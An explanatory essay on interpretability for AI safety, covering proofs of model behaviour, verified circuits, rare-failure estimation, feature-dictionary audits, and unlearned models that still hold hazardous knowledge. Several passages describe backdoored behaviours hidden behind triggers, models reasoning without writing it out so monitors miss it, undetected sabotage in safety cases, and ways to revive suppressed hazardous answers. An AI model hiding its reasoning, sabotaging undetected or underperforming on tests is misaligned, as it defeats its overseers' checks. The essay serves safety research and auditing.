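The fuller explanation also includes the claim that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. The proof now groups the numbers well below the largest and treats each as if it were the most harmful of them, instead of checking every small number separately. This shortens the proof by a further factor of 16 but lowers the accuracy it guarantees by 25 percentage points.

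All three rows describe the same models, so 0.702 means that the proof can't rule out failure on 30 per cent of inputs, not that the models fail on them. Gross and colleagues also counted how many free numbers someone would still need to describe a model's behaviour after accepting the explanation. The count falls from about a billion for brute force to about 16,000 and then 8,000. A more complete explanation leaves less to check, but they got the shorter proof partly by ignoring small, real effects in the model.

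For a model this small, the brute-force proof is the best of the three. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to check, so a guarantee has to come from some understanding of how the model works.

### Assuming the worst about the unexplained remainder

Earlier tests removed a feature or replaced it with a typical value. When an explanation leaves out parts of a model, a proof has to set them to whatever values would hurt the model's performance most, because they might behave differently on an input that nobody has tried. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

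The hardest inputs for the number-finding models show how this weakens the proof. When a model reads 30, 29, 29, 29, the 30 gets about 53 per cent of the attention and the three 29s share the other 47. Copying a number raises its score relative to an alternative by about 21.7 points on average, so the right answer, 30, leads by only (0.53 − 0.47) × 21.7, or about 1.5 points using unrounded figures. The direct path from the last number adds contributions of about 2.5 points in size. A proof that uses the size of these contributions but not their direction must assume that they favour 29, so it can't count the input as correct. On the input 30, 10, 10, 29, the lead is about 12 points, so the proof succeeds even with the same assumption.

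The bound therefore depends on how well the proof handles the remainder, as well as on the explanation. One of the team's tricks applies when a proof adds two effects that both depend on the same number. A simple proof takes the worst case of each effect separately, even if the two worst cases occur at different values of that number. The improved proof first moves the average of the second effect into the first, so only the small variation around that average needs a separate worst case. Without this trick, the accuracy bound for the fuller explanation in the table drops from 0.702 to 0.349, with about the same number of operations.

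Worst-case errors also multiply from one step to the next. Suppose a signal passes through 20 steps, and the explanation predicts the output of each to within 10 per cent. In the worst case, every error is in the same direction, and the final signal is about 6.7 times its predicted size (1.1²⁰). If the errors were random and independent, the typical error at the end would be about 47 per cent. The real errors may well behave this way, but a proof can't rely on that unless someone can show why they aren't all in the same direction.

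Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with a single attention head. Its attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and the strongest pattern in the product is about 620 times as strong as the next. Simplifying the product as a whole caused little error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, so the proof gave no useful guarantee. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

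The worst-case assumption is appropriate for a guarantee about every input, but it can assume more harm than any attacker could cause. The remainder is computed from actual inputs, and there may be no input that sets all its parts to their most harmful values at once. A failed proof isn't evidence that the model is dangerous and doesn't change the safety decision.

### Two explanations of the same network

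A compact proof can show that an explanation is incomplete even if every statement in it is true. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that receive two rearrangements of five objects and must output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

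Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently. One team found that each neuron's weights are combinations of entries from matrices that represent the shuffles. The other found that the weights are nearly constant across families of shuffles, such as all shuffles that send the second object to the fourth place. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say these accounts are inconsistent explanations of the same model, and cite them as a reason researchers need criteria for choosing between explanations.

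The new explanation describes how the neurons together produce the right answer, which neither earlier team had explained. The matrices that represent the shuffles also move a small set of vectors among themselves, and the network has at least one neuron for each pair of these vectors. If there are five evenly spaced vectors, for example, there are 25 pairs. A neuron's input weights fit this pattern exactly when they have both of the properties the earlier teams had found, so both teams had described something real.

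To turn an explanation into a proof, the researchers take these steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads the others in the idealised network.
3. Bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs on which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

If the right answer leads by 10 points in the idealised network and the difference can shift the lead by at most 8, the real network must also be right. In the new explanation, the lead is the same for every input, so one run of the idealised network is enough for step 2.

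The team trained 100 networks and compared the family-based explanation with the new one. The family-based explanation could not guarantee an accuracy above 0 per cent for any network, because the idealised network could differ from the real one by more than its lead for the correct answer. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time brute force needed. Here, adding detail to the explanation made the bound much tighter without making the proof's running time grow faster with network size.

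For about half the networks, even the new explanation guaranteed nothing. The researchers used these failed proofs to find where their understanding was incomplete. Many of the networks lacked some of the required pairs of vectors, or used different projections where the explanation requires a single one. Among the 55 networks without either fault, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent.

Interventions on the network had not revealed this. The team behind the family-based explanation had tested it by changing parts of the network, and the results seemed to support it. Wu, Jaburi and their colleagues made the same changes to a network for which that explanation cannot hold and got similar results. An intervention can refute an explanation, but passing such a test is weaker evidence for the explanation than a tight bound. A loose bound doesn't refute an explanation, because the researchers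 may have been too pessimistic when they translated the explanation into a proof.

### From one layer to a whole model

These proofs took experts a lot of work for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a recipe that would, in principle, work for any model with a crosscoder. A crosscoder is like an SAE but reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The proof treats those features as the explanation and works out how large the reconstruction error can become at each layer:

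ε*ₗ* ≤ *K*ₗ × ε*ₗ*₋₁ + τ*ₗ*

Here εₗ is the largest possible error at layer *l*, Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, and τₗ is the new error that arises when the features at one layer fail to predict those at the next. Suppose each layer can double a difference and adds a new error of 0.1. If the initial error is zero, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 1.5 after four. After ten layers it exceeds 100, which is too large to be useful if the activations have a size of about 1.

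The new error comes partly from interactions between features. A neuron responds to its total input, so the effect of two features together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. The proof simplifies this by keeping only the feature that contributes most to each neuron on each input and counting the rest as error. In an ordinary crosscoder for a small story-writing model, the largest feature accounted for an average of 30 per cent of the total contribution to a neuron, so the other 70 per cent had to be treated as worst-case error.

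The researchers reduced this by penalising interactions when they trained the crosscoder. The largest feature's share rose to 60 per cent with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, and to 80 per cent with a reconstruction error about 20 per cent higher. In one test in a middle layer, they kept only the largest feature at each neuron. The penalised crosscoder retained 63 per cent of the performance it had with all its features, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary one. This suggests that researchers can make an explanation easier to prove things about by choosing different features, without describing the existing ones in more detail.

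Even so, the bounds are informative only for individual neuron layers. They guarantee nothing about the whole model, and the paper says the method isn't yet practical for large models. A team might be able to use such a bound to guarantee something about one layer's calculation, but not about what the model writes, because every later layer can enlarge the error.

### Circuits that hold across a range of inputs

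Other researchers have made more progress with narrower guarantees. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers believe produces some behaviour. To test one, they usually fix all the other components at constant values and check that the output hardly changes on some examples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead requires the circuit to agree with the full network, within a stated tolerance, on every image that differs from a chosen example by less than a set amount.

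They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and give it to a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output over a continuous range of inputs. Their search starts with all the components. They try removing one at a time, and keep a removal only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still agrees with the network. For comparison, they also run the same search with tests on sampled images instead of proofs.

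| Images | Components, sampled search | Circuits that hold across the range | Components, proved search | Time for proved search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled search took less than half a second, but most of its circuits failed to match the network somewhere in the range. All the circuits from the proved search matched it throughout, and they were only one to three components larger on average. That small amount of extra detail made the explanation hold across the whole range instead of only at some points, but the explanation's length would not have shown which components were missing.

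Removing components one at a time doesn't always produce the shortest explanation, though. In one of the paper's examples, a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, returns the second input. One of its components carries the second input, and two others carry the first input and cancel each other out. A circuit of these three breaks if any one is missing, but the component that carries the second input would be enough by itself. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this problem under certain conditions, and give a slower method that finds the smallest possible circuit if it runs long enough.

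The guarantees cover small image classifiers and images very close to the chosen examples, not a photograph of a different traffic sign. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the same idea to attention mechanisms in pretrained transformers. It proves that a finding about a mechanism on one input also holds for all sufficiently small changes to that input. The certificates show differences between published findings that look equally good on single inputs. The range is still narrow for a safety promise, because someone who wants an exploit can ask for it in words very different from the tested prompt.

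### Estimating rare failures without a bound

Gross and colleagues suggest dealing with accumulating errors by giving up worst-case guarantees and assuming that the unexplained remainder behaves typically. This would give an estimate of how often a model fails instead of a proof, and the estimate could be wrong. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes a similar research agenda. The usual way to estimate a failure rate is to run the model on random inputs and count the failures, but this is extremely slow when failures are rare. The organisation hopes to do much better by using the model's structure.

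Its researchers have shown that this can work for simple networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They start with the known distribution of the inputs and calculate, layer by layer, the average of each activation, how the activations vary together, and some measures of how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. The method ignores the finer details of the activations' distribution, which matter little in wide networks with random weights.

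In one test, the researchers estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold. With about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, the method's error was under 30 per cent even for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. Running that many samples would almost certainly produce no such event, so the estimate from sampling would be zero. However, the method has good guarantees only for untrained networks. Training creates structure that violates the calculation's assumptions, and the researchers think they may need a record of the training process to account for it.

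Other methods work on trained language models but still rely on sampling. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a small model would turn a given opening into a toxic story. It did so roughly 13 times in about a million ordinary samples. Their method pauses the model while it is writing and groups the unfinished stories by the similarity of their activations. It copies stories in uncommon groups, drops some from common ones, and weights each story to correct for this, so the estimate is right on average.

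With suitable activations, the method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. When the researchers grouped the stories only by how toxic they already were, the method was less efficient than ordinary sampling, because an early draft seldom shows where the story is going. The activations evidently contain some information about where it is going, and the method can use that information without anyone describing what the activations represent. With 14,336 samples per run, the standard deviation of the estimates was still larger than the probability being estimated, so the estimate from a single run could easily be far off.

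In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied even rarer events, in which a transformer with one to four layers chooses a particular token with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for inputs leading to the token often found none and estimated the probability as zero. The new method works on activations and breaks the event into more likely stages. For example, a chance of one in a billion is the same as nine successive chances of one in ten. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the token, copies them and varies the copies slightly. This requires a model of which activations are realistic, and if that model is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too.

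None of these methods shows what happens if users look for failures. Liu, Didier and their colleagues estimate a probability for one fixed prompt, and Parulekar and Liu estimate one for a stated distribution of inputs. An attacker who tries thousands of prompts is sampling from a different distribution, where the failure may be common.

Even on a fixed distribution, the best estimation method depends on the decision. Parulekar and Liu compared their method with an older one that tends to overestimate rare probabilities. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could do better, because its errors were mostly overestimates. A company deciding whether to release a model might reasonably choose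 the older method for that reason. A team deciding which of a hundred possible failures to investigate first would waste time on its false alarms.

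## Judging a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability

A company that wants to release a model may need to argue that the model can't do something dangerous, such as plan a serious cyberattack. Nobody can yet prove this for every possible prompt to a large model, so searching the model's features is an attractive alternative. If an auditor read the explanations of several million features and found none that described the dangerous skill, the model would seem to lack it.

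### The argument from a missing feature

Written out in full, the auditor's reasoning is:

1. A model with the skill would have a feature for it.
2. The auditor's dictionary would contain that feature.
3. The auditor would recognise the feature from its explanation.
4. The feature would be active on at least some of the text that the auditor uses.
5. The model couldn't do the same thing by combining ordinary features.
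6. The auditor has found no such feature.
7. Therefore, the model lacks the skill.

The conclusion follows if the five assumptions are true, and none of them is absurd. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for security vulnerabilities in Claude 3 Sonnet, so dangerous subjects sometimes have their own features. But the argument needs all five assumptions, and there is some evidence against each.

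(Finding a feature wouldn't settle the matter either. A model has to recognise a request for a weapon in order to refuse it, so a feature that is active on such requests may have more to do with refusing than with building weapons.)

### What a dictionary leaves out

A dictionary of SAE features doesn't contain everything a model computes. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and a rare skill could easily be in that remainder. Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing activations well on average. If a skill mattered on one token in a million and the SAE failed completely on those tokens, the share of variance it explains would fall by less than 0.0001 percentage points, so training would hardly favour a feature for the skill. In the audit of a model with a hidden objective, SAE features pointed to individual quirks but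 apparently not to the idea that connected them.

Even if the dictionary contains the right feature, that feature may be inactive on much of the text it seems to be about. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those known to activate it. A feature might be active only on harmful requests and still miss half of them. Someone who reads only the passages that activate the feature can't discover the requests it misses.

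A detection test can reveal missed passages, but it can't show whether the feature or its description caused the misses. Tian and colleagues therefore tested features without using descriptions. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activate it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new passages of the same kind. They measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages that activated it. In early trials, they also gave GPT-4.1-mini an automatically generated description of the feature, and the new passages were less likely to activate the feature. They suspect that some of the descriptions were too general.

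The team sampled 10,000 features from a roughly million-feature SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B and could test 2,061 of them. Most did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those were at 0.2 or less. An auditor who relied on 50 features with interpretability scores this high should expect about three to miss at least half of the relevant text.

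Human raters confirmed that the writing model hadn't caused the failures. In a blind test, they judged 62 new passages that had failed to activate their features. They rated 79 per cent as indistinguishable from passages that did activate them, compared with 83 per cent for real activating passages. Each feature's score is rough because it comes from only ten passages. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 of the 1,347 would score 0.5 or lower by chance. Some of the 82 are therefore probably more sensitive than their scores suggest, but chance can't explain the 23 lowest scores.

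The features that matter most to an auditor are also the least likely to be tested. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and any that often stopped activating when the team shortened the passages. A feature for an unusual and dangerous skill could easily have too few examples to be included.

A larger dictionary can include rarer features, but across seven types of SAE, average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. One known cause is feature absorption. Because training favours using few features at a time, a general feature such as "maths" may become inactive wherever a more specific one, such as "algebra", is active. If a larger dictionary gained a feature for buffer overflows, the invented "software vulnerabilities" feature might stop activating on them, even though its label would still seem to cover them. An auditor who monitored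 only the general feature would then miss them.

### Features that an auditor could overlook

An auditor might also have the right feature and not recognise it. The neuron that adds "John" for both John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel has an automatic description, but Shone and Dunlap point out that the description doesn't mention John. It covers only the text that activates the neuron. If a neuron like this added a dangerous fact instead of a name, an auditor searching the descriptions would probably miss it. A short phrase about the neuron's output would help, but more detail about the text that activates it wouldn't.

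The assumption that the feature would be active on the auditor's text is weak when the skill needs an unusual prompt. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons can help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. One model had learned to talk about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, none of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared.

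An auditor with access to neuron readings still identified this behaviour in all three attempts. The study's methods compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, so they can detect a change in the weights without triggering the behaviour. This is good evidence that looking inside a model can reveal things that testing misses. The methods help less with a skill the model learned during its main training, because the auditor has no otherwise identical model without the skill.

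The least plausible assumption behind a claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill may be that the model couldn't assemble the skill from ordinary features. Shone and Dunlap found that even a single fact usually depends on many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. 新智元 reports that for 15 of the 18 facts they tested, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose the fact. When they intervened on the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. The model evidently still had enough related information to make a sensible guess. An auditor looking for a single neuron that represented the whole fact would probably not have found one, even though the model knew the fact.

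A dangerous skill could combine features that each look harmless. To exploit a software flaw, a coding model has to follow how a program uses memory and work out which inputs reach a particular line. Programmers do both to fix bugs, so every feature involved could have an accurate and harmless description. An auditor who approved the features one at a time would then miss what the model can do with them together.

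### How much a failed search is worth

A search that finds nothing is still some evidence of absence. Let *p* be the auditor's initial estimate of the probability that the model has the skill, and *m* the probability that the search would miss a skill that is there. If the search never gives a false alarm, the probability that the model has the skill after the auditor finds nothing is

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

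Suppose an auditor searches a dictionary of a model's features for signs of a dangerous skill. If the model has the skill, the search succeeds only if the model needs a dedicated feature for it, the dictionary contains that feature, the auditor's text activates it, and the auditor recognises it. If each condition has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the search would find the skill 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴) and miss it 59 per cent of the time. If the auditor initially put the chance of the skill at 20 per cent, a failed search would lower it only to about 13 per cent.

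Those figures are invented, but researchers can estimate *m* by hiding behaviours in models and counting how many an auditor finds. Shone and Dunlap's audit did this with 58 fine-tuned models that had hidden behaviours and 10 that did not. Claude Opus 5.5 examined each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools. 新智元 gives the results:

| What the auditor could use | Hidden behaviours identified |
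|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Both, plus neuron readings | 75% |

A miss rate of 25 per cent would lower the estimated chance that the model has the skill from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. That reduction is useful, but hardly enough to declare that a model lacks a skill that could kill people. The true miss rate for a skill from pretraining is probably higher, since the better auditors in this study could look at exactly what fine-tuning had changed. The study also involved no disagreement among developers about what a model could do, because the researchers knew every answer in advance and a second copy of Opus 5.5 marked the results against descriptions of the training.

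### Unlearned models that still know the answers

Unlearning is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. It provides a good test of claims that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, because researchers know the original model had it. Developers usually judge success by the model's scores on questions about the dangerous subject. *The WMDP Benchmark*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes the best-known set, which uses 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

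A low score could mean that the model has lost the knowledge or only that the knowledge is harder to get at. To tell which, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost. They then tested the model on other such facts that it couldn't deduce from the first set. Accuracy on these returned to 88 per cent of its original level, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

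Shone and Dunlap looked inside such models to find out how the knowledge is hidden. They took 23 publicly available models that had been trained to forget a collection of cybersecurity texts, and tested them in two ways on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions. In the usual test, the model picks the letter A, B, C or D. Some of the models scored close to 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. In the other test, the researchers removed the letters and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer. 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

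The usual multiple-choice test requires a model both to recall the answer and to match it to a letter, so training can lower the score by damaging either step. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

They found two ways in which this happens. In some models, text about cybersecurity works like a backdoor trigger, shifting the model's activations in a way that disrupts the rest of the calculation. The methods that looked most successful in the usual test seem to work like this. In other models, the model appears to reach the right answer partway through its layers and then suppresses it just before the output. This group includes models trained with gradient ascent, which makes the forbidden text less likely, and with three related methods, NPO, SimNPO and TAR. These four methods increase the activations of some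 neurons that are active on all text, typically by 3 to 50 times and, with TAR, by several hundred times.

Each explanation suggests an intervention that should bring the answers back, and 新智元 reports the results of two:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Return a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning | In several models, some of the suppressed answers became the most probable again |
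| Remove the one direction in which cybersecurity text shifts the activations (K-FADE and CUT methods) | The share of questions with the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84% |

The result for K-FADE and CUT matters most for judging claims of absence. Before the intervention, these models ranked the right answer first on fewer than half of the questions, so by the probability test they would apparently have counted among the successes. Removing one direction showed that they had kept much of the knowledge too. The nine models that didn't rank the right answers first on most questions may therefore not have lost what they knew. (They may have, of course, but the probability test can't show it.)

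The figure of 14 out of 23 came from a different way of scoring, and Deeb and Roger's came from fine-tuning. Neither method requires anyone to explain a feature. The neuron-level work added an explanation of why the scores were low and showed how little it takes to reverse the effect. A developer who knows that unlearning has installed a switch can expect attackers to look for prompts that don't flip it. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports a similar result from a study that used only questions and prompts. Standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten specific information, but changing the questions and using strategic prompts suggested otherwise.

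The detail that helped was causal. The neurons that suppress the answers in the second group of models are active on all text, so a description of what activates them would be unlikely to mention hacking, and an auditor searching descriptions for dangerous subjects would overlook them. The researchers learned what these neurons do by changing them back.

A model may also give wrong answers without any unlearning. In preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence saying that the user meant to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about the level of guessing. They traced the drop to features for harm and refusal that together reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Steering a single refusal feature downward raised accuracy to 93 per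 cent. A test of dangerous knowledge often makes its purpose obvious, so a model that behaves like this could score low on questions it can answer.

In all of these cases, researchers used a model's internals to refute a claim that it lacked some knowledge. Refuting such a claim is much easier than confirming it. Recovering the knowledge once shows that it was there, but if an attempt fails, a better one might succeed.

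### What 30,000 clean tests establish

Testing a model's behaviour directly avoids the assumptions about features, and statistics can say exactly how much a clean result is worth. The formula for checking an alarm's false-alarm rate works here too, turned round to give the rate instead of the number of tests. If *n* independent prompts produce no dangerous response, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of dangerous responses, *p*, is within this bound:

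*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 30,000 clean tests, the bound is about 1 in 10,000. The auditor would need three million clean tests to lower the bound to one in a million. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would still allow up to 10,000 dangerous responses among 100 million requests.

The formula assumes the draws are independent. If someone produced the 30,000 prompts by rewording 300 originals, and the model treats all versions of an original alike, the auditor has only 300 independent tests, so the bound is 1 in 100.

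It also assumes that the auditor notices every hit. If each dangerous event has only a probability *s* of being noticed, the bound becomes

*p* ≤ 3/(*ns*)

The bound an auditor can put on the rate of a dangerous activity depends on the sensitivity of the feature used to detect it. Suppose an auditor runs 30,000 prompts and the feature never activates. If its sensitivity is 0.2, like the worst of Tian and colleagues' well-explained features, the upper bound on the activity's rate is 1 in 2,000, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that perfect sensitivity would give. If the feature always misses one kind of relevant text, the test gives no bound for that kind.

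Most importantly, the bound holds only for the distribution that the prompts came from. Suppose a model writes working exploits whenever a request has a certain unusual form, and 1 in 100,000 prompts in that distribution has this form. There is a 74 per cent chance that none of the 30,000 tests includes it (0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). The bound of 1 in 10,000 would then be correct for ordinary traffic, but an attacker who discovered the form and used it in every request would get a working exploit each time.

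An auditor who suspected this form could draw 300 prompts from it alone. The first would probably reveal the failure, and if none did, the auditor could bound the failure rate for that kind of request at 1 in 100. It is hard to know which unusual prompts to try, but descriptions of features can help. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used to describe neurons could also write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. An auditor could similarly use descriptions to produce prompts that a random sample would almost never contain. The descriptions wouldn't have to be complete, or even especially reliable, because a false one would only waste some tests.

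### How developers argue the point

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It often includes an inability argument, which is meant to show that the model couldn't cause a certain harm even if it or its user tried. A developer picks tasks that the harm would require, makes a serious effort to get the model to do them, and reports that it fails. The tasks must be no harder than causing the harm, because a model could fail a harder task and still be dangerous. The effort to get the model to succeed matters as much as the choice of tasks. Given Deeb and Roger's result, a developer who claims that a model has lost some dangerous knowledge should at least have tried to recover it by fine-tuning the model on related facts.

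Anthropic made an early attempt at such a case for Claude Opus 4 in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which considers evidence up to 20 August 2025. An internal stress-testing team and the outside evaluator METR reviewed the report. According to *sabotage risk report*, an unofficial summary, Anthropic was moderately confident that the model lacked coherent dangerous goals and the ability to carry out complex sabotage undetected, and judged the risk of sabotage to be very low but not negligible.

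The claim about capabilities covers two abilities, doing the harm and doing it unnoticed. Whether a model can act unnoticed depends partly on the monitoring, so better monitoring could make the claim true of a more capable model. The claim could also become false if the model got better at hiding its actions, even if it got no better at sabotage.

There are signs of this second change. Developers watch for sabotage partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey considers this a reason to improve monitors that read activations directly.

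Interpretability can support the claim that a model can't commit sabotage undetected, even if no one has shown that it lacks the skills for it. The claim holds if a monitor that reads the model's activations would catch the sabotage. An engineer can measure how often the monitor catches planted cases, which is much easier than showing that a skill doesn't exist anywhere in the weights. However, real sabotage might look different from the planted cases.

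Anthropic's later risk reports judge the danger from each model by both its known capabilities and the safeguards in place. In the report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models, and expected that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep the risk low. In the Risk Report of 14 August 2026, it raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. These categories are coarse, but the increase is what one would expect if it is becoming harder to argue that models lack the necessary skills.

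A safety case that can't rely on a model's inability has to rely more on safeguards, which can fail for mundane reasons. For eleven months, the classifiers meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considers this the most serious disclosure in the August report. Nobody could have discovered this failure by studying the model's features.

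### Whether full understanding is a realistic goal

Failing to find a feature for a dangerous capability would be much stronger evidence that the model lacks it if the auditor's dictionary of features were complete. This was part of the original appeal of breaking models down into features. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* listed the difficulty of certifying that a model is truly safe among the problems caused by not understanding what happens inside it.

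Both of the largest interpretability groups have since turned to more immediate work, starting with Google DeepMind's team. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that the team was disappointed by progress, including its own, in reverse-engineering whole networks. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models acting in complex environments over long chains of reasoning. The team now chooses tasks with measurable results, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have planted. It tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only if those fail.

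Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. It had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. The team wants to catch misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour after it happens. Neither aim requires a complete list of the model's abilities.

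In a 2025 interview, the podcaster Robert Wiblin introduced the DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda as someone who no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. In a passage quoted in *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds*, Nanda says that models are too messy for researchers ever to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability". A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is one of those guarantees.

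The best argument for still seeking a systematic account of the whole model is that practical methods mostly detect what someone has thought to look for. A team can build a monitor for sabotage or a test for hacking, but a skill that nobody anticipated might show up only in such an account. Researchers also can't know in advance that producing one is impossible, and the evidence has changed since Nanda gave that interview.

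Cammarata is the most optimistic about how much of a network can be understood. The image model InceptionV1 supplied much of the early evidence that single neurons often do several jobs, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of those neurons became easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that only about 2 to 4 per cent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B are not yet understood, and the results for models with trillions of parameters look similar. Cammarata warns that such percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much weight is given to weak activations.

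These results make a full account of a model's features look more achievable than it did in 2023, but we can't yet safely conclude that a model lacks a capability because we found no feature for it. Most of the evidence concerns strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent, which suggests that the model's performance depends mostly on the strong ones. But loss is an average over ordinary text, so it could easily rise this little even if the model had lost a rare skill that depends on weak activations.

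The unexplained neurons could also be more than enough to hide a dangerous capability. If researchers failed to understand 2 per cent of the 460,000 neurons in a model like those in the unlearning study, about 9,200 would remain unexplained. In some of those models, a few dozen neurons were enough to bring suppressed answers back. Even an auditor who understood every neuron separately would still have to work out what the model could do by using them together.
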